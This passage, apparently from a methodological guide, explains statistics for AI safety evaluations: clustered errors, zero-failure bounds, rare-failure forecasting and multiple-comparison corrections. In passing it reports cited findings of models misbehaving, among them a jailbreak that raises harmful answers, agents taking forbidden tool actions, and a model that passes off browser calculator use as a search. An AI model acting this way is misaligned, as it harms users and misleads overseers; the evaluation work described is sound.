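Moderate clustering could produce the assumed correlation. Suppose the 12 items that only A failed came from five templates, which contributed 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 items, and the 2 items that only B failed came from two other templates, one from each. The correlation would then be about 0.2, and the result stops being significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.1.

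A reviewer who has the item results and template labels can calculate the standard error directly, instead of assuming a correlation, by using the clustered standard error that Miller adapted from the social sciences. The analyst adds up the items' deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares each cluster's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. Unrelated deviations within a cluster mostly cancel before the squaring, but deviations with the same sign accumulate and make the standard error larger. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

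Even a small correlation between items can matter when clusters are large. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, yet with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the test contains. Accounting for clustering raised the number of neighbouring pairs of models for which the test was too small from four to six, out of nine.

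Repeated attempts at one item also form a cluster. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether AI agents take harmful actions through their tools, pooled about 252 attempts for each model and condition and reported that it could detect differences of 10 to 13 points. The researchers ran each scenario three times in each configuration, and they acknowledge that their test ignores the resulting correlation. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run from each set of three, which cut the sample to about 84, and repeated this 100 times. Of 16 significant comparisons, 13 stayed significant every time. Reviewers can ask for this check even when the correlation is unknown.

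### More variants cannot replace more templates

Writing more variants of the same 20 templates would not give the developer enough independent items, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of clusters divided by r. With 20 templates and r = 0.2, the limit is 100 items, less than half of the 212 that the paired comparison needs. About 60 templates with 10 variants each would be enough, as would 212 templates with one item each.

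This matters more as models make variants easier to produce. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 200 harmful requests into a benchmark of 216,486 harmful and benign prompts in 60 languages. The expansion lets them compare the same request across languages, and it exposed failures that an English test would miss. Olmo, for example, complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. But a claim about harmful requests in general would still be based on only 200 original requests. If the correlation between variants of the same request were 0.2, the benchmark would give no more information for that claim than 1,000 independent prompts, however many variants it included.

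*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more test scores vary when the problems come from only a few templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics templates that generate many versions of a problem with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and recorded one small model's score on each test. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Two tests built from 10 templates could therefore easily differ by 10 points with no change in the model.

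The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide with either 100 templates or 10, so a reviewer could not tell from its width that 10 were too few. The interval contained the model's score on the full pool 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with 10. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so a model that solved one version of a template usually solved the others.

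These results concern one model's mathematics scores, and a safety test could have a higher or lower correlation. The correlation would be higher if a model refused every variant of a template because it recognized the wording, and lower if it refused some and answered others depending on the substance named. Comparing two models also cancels some of the template's effect, since a template that is hard for A is often hard for B. That is why the invented example assumes a correlation of 0.2. Qiu found that the correlation also differs between systems on the same test, so a developer should not just reuse one measured on a different kind of benchmark.

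### Why the corrections fail with few clusters

Calculating the clustered standard error requires estimating how much clusters differ from one another. An evaluation with 20 templates provides 20 cluster sums for this estimate, but one with two templates provides almost no information. With only one cluster, the deviations from the average add up to exactly zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies perfect precision even though this design is the least informative.

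With more than one cluster, the estimated standard error still tends to be too small, because the overall average is calculated from those same clusters and so lies closer to them than the true average does. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, warn that it is sometimes much too small when there are few clusters. A partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. That value is 2.09 for 20 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 12.7 for two. For models A and B, this raises the clustered p-value from about 0.10 to about 0.12.

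The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, has the same weakness. On the mathematics problems, Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the full-pool score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test built from 12 code repositories. The intervals were right 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one, because every resample was identical.

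The missing information has to come from outside the test, so Qiu estimated the correlation from other data and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated tests, this raised coverage to 93–98% for the mathematics problems and to 94% or 95% for the programming tasks. Results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to plan the programming test for a typical new system. For the mathematics test, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. A safety developer who has run earlier models on the same items already has the data to estimate the correlation.

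The reviewer also has to decide what counts as a cluster. The invented test has 20 templates spread over ten categories of harm, and either the templates or the categories could be the clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of calculating the standard error at each level and using the largest. However, a group adds chance variation only if another version of the test could contain different groups. Qiu showed this with a mathematics test grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups varied between draws, and 99% when it was fixed. If every version of the developer's test would cover the same ten categories in the same proportions, the templates are the right clusters. If the developer wants to claim that B is safer in categories nobody tested, the right clusters are the categories, of which there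 are only ten.

### "No significant difference" is not evidence of equal safety

After the correction for templates, the difference between A and B is no longer significant, but the 95% interval still includes an 11-point improvement. If B had failed on 15% of items and A on 10%, the developer could have written "no significant regression (p = 0.10)" even though the data are compatible with an 11-point rise in the failure rate.

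A claim of equal safety needs an equivalence test. Before the evaluation, the developer states a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject that the new model is worse by more than the margin and one to reject that it is better by more than the margin. Using a 5% threshold for each test is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. For A and B, the clustered 90% interval for the fall runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the data would show equivalence only if the margin were more than 10.1 points.

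Safety claims often need only one of these tests, because it isn't a problem if the new model is much safer. That test, called a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a rise in failures larger than the margin. Suppose two models have the same true failure rate and disagree on 7% of items, as A and B did. Showing with 80% power that the new model is no more than 2 percentage points worse takes about 1,080 independent items. Showing with the same power that the models are within 2 points of each other takes about 1,500. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

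*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. It examines models that send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Operators can make these models faster by using fewer experts, and they usually check only that accuracy holds up. The study gave each model the same 472 harmful requests with and without the speed-up, then applied McNemar's exact test to the requests whose outcome changed. With a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the speed-up raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 46.6% to 65.0%. To claim no change, the study required the 90% interval for the difference to lie within 3 points of zero.

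Potraghloo and colleagues also reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, which moved the rate by up to 2.75 points, so a much smaller margin would have been hard to meet. Their proposed fix uses all the experts at the start of each response. When they tested it on 889 new requests, using an analysis specified in advance, the rate still rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and they claim non-inferiority for only two of the three models. Relying on non-significant differences could have hidden the distinction between those two models and the third.

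### Some evaluations are large enough

Bowyer and colleagues argue that language model evaluations rarely have many independent items, but an audit of a neighbouring field found that most tests had enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 eligible claims, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. Five reported too little to assess. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough items for a 2-point margin, even when Singh assumed that the models disagreed more often, at the upper quartile of comparable cases. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed an estimated 2,010, though it would have enough if the rate of disagreement were slightly lower.

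Singh describes the test as one of equivalence in both directions, but the sample-size formula gives only about 60% power for that test. Reaching 80% would take 39% more items. The formula does give 80% power for showing that the compressed model is no more than 2 points worse. Users of a compressed model mostly care whether it is worse, and the result still holds for that question.

The audit shows that reviewers should do the calculation before concluding that a test is too small. It is weaker evidence about safety evaluations. Accuracy benchmarks often have thousands of items, whereas AdvBench has 520 and HarmBench 400. The calculation also treats the items as independent. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable for an accuracy of 70%, but it would allow a failure rate of 1% to triple.

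Even in that field, the claims could not be checked despite large samples. None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance, so Singh had to supply one, and none released the item results for the tasks behind its claim. Item results matter because a small net change in accuracy can hide many changes on individual items. In 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy.

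A reviewer can do every calculation in this section with a file that gives each item's number, its template number and whether each model passed or failed it. The file takes up a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions. It doesn't include the prompts, so a safety developer can share it even if they have good reason to keep dangerous prompts secret.

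## Check what a result of zero failures can support

In one severe category of the invented report, model B has 0 failures in 40 items. The usual interval formula is useless here because it gives a standard error of zero when the observed rate is 0%. A model that fails on one such request in 50 would pass all 40 items 45% of the time, so this result does not show that B never fails in this category.

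### The upper bound after zero failures

If the true failure rate is p, each item passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent items all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

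For 0 failures in 40 items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. For 0 in 520, the size of AdvBench, it is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit for 0 in 40 is 8.8%. Either is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

Establishing an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate takes 299,572 independent trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000. At 10 to 50 cents a run, the cost quoted earlier for browser agents, the trials would cost $30,000 to $150,000. A large developer could afford this, but it would struggle to write 300,000 independent items.

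The 40 items in the severe category are probably not independent either. Suppose they come from four templates with 10 variants each. If the variants of a template always pass or fail together, there are only four independent trials and the bound is 53%. For milder clustering, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, and advises against putting the effective sample size into the formula. With a correlation of 0.2 between variants, the beta-binomial bound is about 13%.

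*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to report such a result. The study checked an evaluation procedure for false positives and found none in 20 components. It reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, compared this with a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance, and stated that the result did not mean the procedure has no false positives. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gave 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the study reports that figure as descriptive only.

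### From the bound to failures in use

A bound of 0.57% allows up to 5,700 failures per million uses, and a bound of 7.2% allows up to 72,000. Applying these bounds to real use assumes that the test items are a random sample of real uses, run with the same settings and safeguards. It also assumes that the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the 5,700 becomes about 29,000.

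Test items rarely match real use. Most safety tests consist of dangerous requests, which are a small share of traffic. If one use in 1,000 resembles the 520 items and no other use can cause this failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 5,700 per million to about 6. The mismatch can also hide failures. A model that fails on every dangerous request in a language the test omits can still show zero failures, however many users write in that language. As Kaur points out, without some assumption that links the test to real use, zero failures in the test put no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

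In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's test results with failure rates in ChatGPT traffic. One set of tests uses real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. On its extremism prompts, four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0%, while their rates in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4 also had a failure rate of 0.0% on prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but 11.4 failures per 100,000 responses in real use. A test of a few hundred items would usually miss a rate that low even if its items matched real use.

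The researchers mainly propose a way to improve the match. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the result. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that these forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, and later measured a rate of 35.2. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a forecast is most useful.

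Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. According to OpenAI, 95% of forecasts from one public dataset were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use.

Even when the test conversations are realistic, the sample size limits how rare a failure the test can detect. OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The limit is higher when nobody knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed that their audit would reliably notice only those that appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. If the audit had been certain to notice a behaviour that appeared even once, the rule of three would put the limit at 1 in 230,000.

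### How far a clean result should change the odds

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, measures how much finding zero failures should change someone's mind. The company may benefit from demand for more skilled testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Suppose a model has either a worrying failure rate of 0.1% or an acceptable one of 0.05%. On 520 independent items, the probability of zero failures is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, at the worrying rate and 0.9995^520, or 77.1%, at the acceptable rate. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the worrying rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Someone who started at even odds should therefore lower the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to 44%.

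The same test is much more informative about higher failure rates. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the probabilities of a clean result are 0.5% and 7.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.073, so a clean result lowers the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to 7%. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 items on average, so a clean result would be surprising, whereas a model that fails 0.1% of the time would average only about half a failure.

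Choosing a different acceptable rate would not make the first result strong evidence. Even if we compared a failure rate of 0.1% with a rate of zero, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59.

The number of items needed to divide the odds by a factor F is roughly

n = ln(F) / (p − q)

where p is the worrying rate and q the acceptable one. When q is half of p, dividing the odds by 10 takes 458 items at a worrying rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 460,514 at 0.001%. Kaur derives F from the costs of the decision. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, F should be 100. That takes 915 items at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

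Kaur calculates that, at a worrying rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 items carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favor the acceptable rate. As Kaur notes, one failure is still fewer than the expected five. Only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27% does a single failure favor the worrying rate while a clean result favors the acceptable rate and carries more weight. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of it, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

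### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes filling in a 22-field template for each model and each category of harm before counting a clean result as evidence of safety. The table groups the fields and shows them filled in for the severe category of the invented report.

| What the template asks for | Model B, severe category |
|---|---|
| Category of harm and the threat it represents | Category only |
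| Method of testing (fixed prompts or an adaptive attack) | Fixed prompts |
| Unit of trial, number of trials, number of failures | Item, 40, 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation between related items, effective sample size | Missing |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 7.2% |
| Upper bound that allows for related items | About 13% if the correlation is 0.2 |
| Smallest difference worth detecting, fixed in advance, and power | Missing |
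| Required strength of evidence, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Missing |
| How often the method finds the failure in unsafe and in acceptable models | Missing |
| Evidence per trial, and the likelihood ratio of the whole result | Cannot be computed without the previous row |
| Strongest claim the design supports | An upper bound on similar items |
| Match with real use, consistency across rewordings, results on new kinds of attack | Missing |
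| Whether the rate may be too low for any feasible test | Missing |

As Kaur says, developers already hold the data for the counts and the bounds, and a reviewer should insist on both. Kaur says the same of the rates at which a method finds failures in unsafe and acceptable models, but this is doubtful because measuring those rates takes extra experiments on models whose safety is already known.

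### Tests aimed at the failure

Those two rates matter because a test aimed at a specific failure can be far more informative than a large set of general prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same. But a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a clean result reassuring. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

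These percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones.

A targeted attack can find a failure without showing how often it happens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also draws this distinction. Plain sampling can't supply the rate either when the failure's probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the observed rate is then almost always zero, so it can't distinguish one tiny probability from another.

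Importance sampling estimates rare failure rates from fewer responses by making failures more common and then correcting for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew responses from an altered, less safe version of each model and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to write a given harmful response, that response counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

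Testing each request only once can miss many failures. In the same study, researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single attempt, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Some of those may be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The estimates also apply only to the exact wording tested, since ordinary rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

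Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside reviewers can use it only on open models or with the developer's help. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than an altered one, repeatedly shifting effort toward partly written responses that look more likely to end in a failure.

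### Forecasts from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, used these to forecast failures in a much larger number of uses. They give each prompt a risk score based on the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both get a refusal, but one may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The score is

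s = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold s tends to fall in a straight line as s rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. With 1,000 test prompts, they can observe the score that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds and use the line to predict the score that one in 90,000 exceeds.

They tried this on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the others missed by more than three orders of magnitude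 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and searched them for a key word, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so none covers attackers who adapt or users who start asking for new things.

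*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset. The forecasts were of the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. This was a hard test, because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' minimum. The first word of a response is also a crude measure of harm.

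Their explanation also applies to larger tests. In an artificial test they built, one especially effective kind of attack makes up 0.32% of prompts. A sample of 44 prompts would contain none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while 891 later uses would include at least one about 94% of the time. When the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If the scores on those prompts carry little information about the rare attacks, no forecasting method can make up for the missing attacks.

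Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts with their better risk estimates, but they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and the later uses. Nearly every request would therefore appear in both sets, which makes forecasting much easier than it would be for new requests. Reviewers of such a forecast should ask how the developer separated the two sets and how many prompts they used to fit the line.

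## Count the comparisons behind each reported finding

At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The invented report compares models A and B in ten categories of harm, so it has ten chances of a false finding. If the tests are independent and the models don't differ in any category, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 tests, it is 64%.

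Ranking even ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests and block harmful ones. If all ten had been equally accurate, a 5% threshold would have produced 2.25 false differences on average. Because the pairs share models, false differences tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is about 63%, compared with 90% for 45 independent tests. Young therefore required a p-value below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. The paper highlights only the nine comparisons with the most accurate model, but 45 is still the right number to divide by because that model was chosen based on the results.

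### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The 200 items in the invented report are too few for a comparison by category. A and B disagree on only 14 of them, and McNemar's exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, so at most two categories could be significant. Suppose the developer therefore ran more items in each category and obtained these p-values, all for decreases in the failure rate.

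| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six of the ten categories pass the 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5%, and only one category passes. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, however the tests are related, and ten chances of 0.5% add up to 5%. A reviewer can also multiply a reported p-value by the number of comparisons and compare the result with the original 5% threshold, so a p-value of 0.008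 becomes 0.08 and doesn't pass.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes finds more significant differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The threshold can rise after the first result passes because, if that result is real, at most nine comparisons without a true difference remain. If it is a false positive, the error has already happened. In the example, 0.001 passes and 0.008 fails against 0.0056, so Holm's method also leaves one significant category.

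The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The analyst ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest, compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/10, and finds the highest rank where the p-value is at or below that threshold. The results at that rank and every lower rank count as findings, even if some missed their own thresholds. Here the highest such rank is 3 (0.012 against 0.015), so three categories pass. A long list of findings may still include some false ones, and the guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

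The calculations are easy, but deciding which comparisons to count takes judgement. A sensible rule is to count every comparison that the developer could have used to support the same claim. If the developer chose the overall failure rate as the main comparison in advance, that result needs no correction for the ten categories, which are then supporting detail. If the developer could have announced a safer model because the failure rate fell in any one category, the ten category comparisons and the overall comparison all count.

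The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary in model evaluations, because comparisons that share items tend to be correlated. Arawjo's evalstats software accounts for this by widening the confidence intervals for all pairs of models jointly, so that they have the stated coverage as a set.

### Comparisons that readers cannot see

None of these methods can correct for comparisons that the developer does not report. A developer may try several prompts, graders or subgroups and report only the most favorable result.

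Researchers can get very different results just by changing the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions that shared the same definition of harm. One grader model used each version to grade the same responses from six models to the 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and it varied by up to 20.1 percentage points even among versions that differed only in surface wording. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer with another (15.0% against 16.8%).

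Most of that variation came from copyright requests, where the failure rate changed by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Choosing a different version would probably change the result less for a developer who tests for help with weapons or cybercrime. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which version was most accurate.

Analysts also make choices after grading. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models become less safe inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. It listed 29 choices an analyst could make and ran 384 combinations of nine of them. One scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's answer. In the main analysis, this scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, yet 74.2% of the combinations found a significant improvement. The result was much more stable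 for a scaffold that splits each task into parts. That scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, and the effect was significant in all 18 combinations of a smaller, primary set.

Testing several models does not protect against this. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

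### Why the best of several equal variants looks better than it is

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Suppose the developer of model B saved ten, all with a true failure rate of 15%, so the new training method made no difference. On 200 independent items, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the sampling errors were independent across checkpoints, the lowest measured rate would be, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. The developer would pick that checkpoint and report a failure rate of about 11%, an apparent improvement of 3.9 points.

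The checkpoints answer the same items, so they share some of their luck. If their scores have correlation ρ, the expected improvement from selection alone is

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.70, as between A and B, the bias is 2.1 points. The factor is 1.54 for ten variants and grows slowly, reaching 1.87 for 20. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new items removes the bias, because its luck on the old items does not carry over.

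In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect by entering the same model twice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. They also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4.

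In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of selection inflates the top score on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that selection inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven benchmarks.

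On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The adjustment lowers that score to 78.3%, and the method puts 13 entries in a top tier whose order the test can't determine. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring that winner on the other half. The first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 points after. None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety, but the inflation comes from chance variation among close competitors, so ranking models by failure rate would have the same problem.

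A reviewer rarely knows how many variants a developer tried, but can calculate how many would make the result non-significant. The paired p-value for A and B was 0.013. A Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of variants, giving 0.039 for three and 0.052 for four, so the result stays below 0.05 with at most three variants, even before accounting for shared templates. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give a more exact version that accounts for similarity between variants. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also audited 394 claims that one model beats the next on a public leaderboard, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even if the developers had tried only one variant.

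### Different rules for finding harm and claiming improvement

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to find. A test that detects a given rise in the failure rate 80% of the time at the 5% threshold detects it only 50% of the time at Bonferroni's threshold for ten comparisons. Restoring 80% power takes about 70% more items.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is controversial in safety work. The argument for it is that a developer who searches enough categories will always find one that improved, and that false alarms waste time and teach people to ignore warnings. The argument against it is that it makes real harms easier to miss, and a missed harm can be far worse than a false alarm. Statisticians who monitor drug trials for side effects usually worry more about missing a real one than about raising a false alarm.

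Suppose the ten p-values above came from rises in the failure rate. After a Bonferroni or Holm correction, the developer could report one regression and describe the other five results below 0.05 as not statistically significant. That would be badly misleading, because if nothing had changed and the tests were independent, six or more of the ten p-values would fall below 0.05 only about three times in a million. Something almost certainly got worse, even if we can't tell from the data exactly which categories did.

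Claims of improvement and screens for harm need different rules. A developer who claims that a category improved should correct for every category tested, preferably with Holm's method. A developer screening for harm can flag every category with a p-value below 0.05 without correction, or use Benjamini-Hochberg if there are hundreds, and then retest the flagged categories on new items. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction. The retest should be larger than the screen, because if each test detects a real harm 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Drug researchers also pool evidence across related side effects, and evaluators could do the same with related categories of harm.

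Evaluators can also correct for missed harms. Williams and colleagues searched real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They set an upper limit in advance on how many kinds there might be and divided the 5% by that limit, so that the total chance of missing any sufficiently common kind stayed below 5%.

### The tool-call safety study

*Mind the GAP*, a study of harmful actions by AI agents, is a good example of open reporting. It tested six models with three versions of their standing instructions: one neutral, one that stressed safety, and one that encouraged tool use. For each model, the study compared how often the model avoided forbidden actions under each pair of versions, making 18 planned comparisons in total. All 18 had p-values below 0.05, and 16 were also below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The other two compared the neutral and tool-encouraging versions,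 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017). The researchers did not correct their later analyses, such as comparisons between industries, but they labelled them exploratory.

Holm's method would have kept all 18. After the 16 smallest p-values pass, the next threshold is 0.05/2, or 0.025, which the p-value of 0.007 meets. The last threshold is 0.05, which the p-value of 0.017 meets.

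But both p-values are probably too small, because the test ignores the correlation between repeated runs, as the researchers concede. The dependence may also go beyond the three runs they mention. Claude's rate of avoiding forbidden actions fell from 80% to 74%, and a p-value of 0.007 for that drop fits about 756 attempts per version, not the 252 in the study's power calculation. The larger figure combines three monitoring settings, so each combination of scenario and wording appears nine times. If those nine results had a correlation of only 0.1, the two p-values would rise to about 0.04 and 0.08, and neither would pass Holm's method.

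The main result is much stronger. Instructions that stressed safety helped all six models and raised GPT-5.2's rate from 31% to 73%. The researchers repeatedly checked their results using only one run per configuration, and all six comparisons stayed significant every time.

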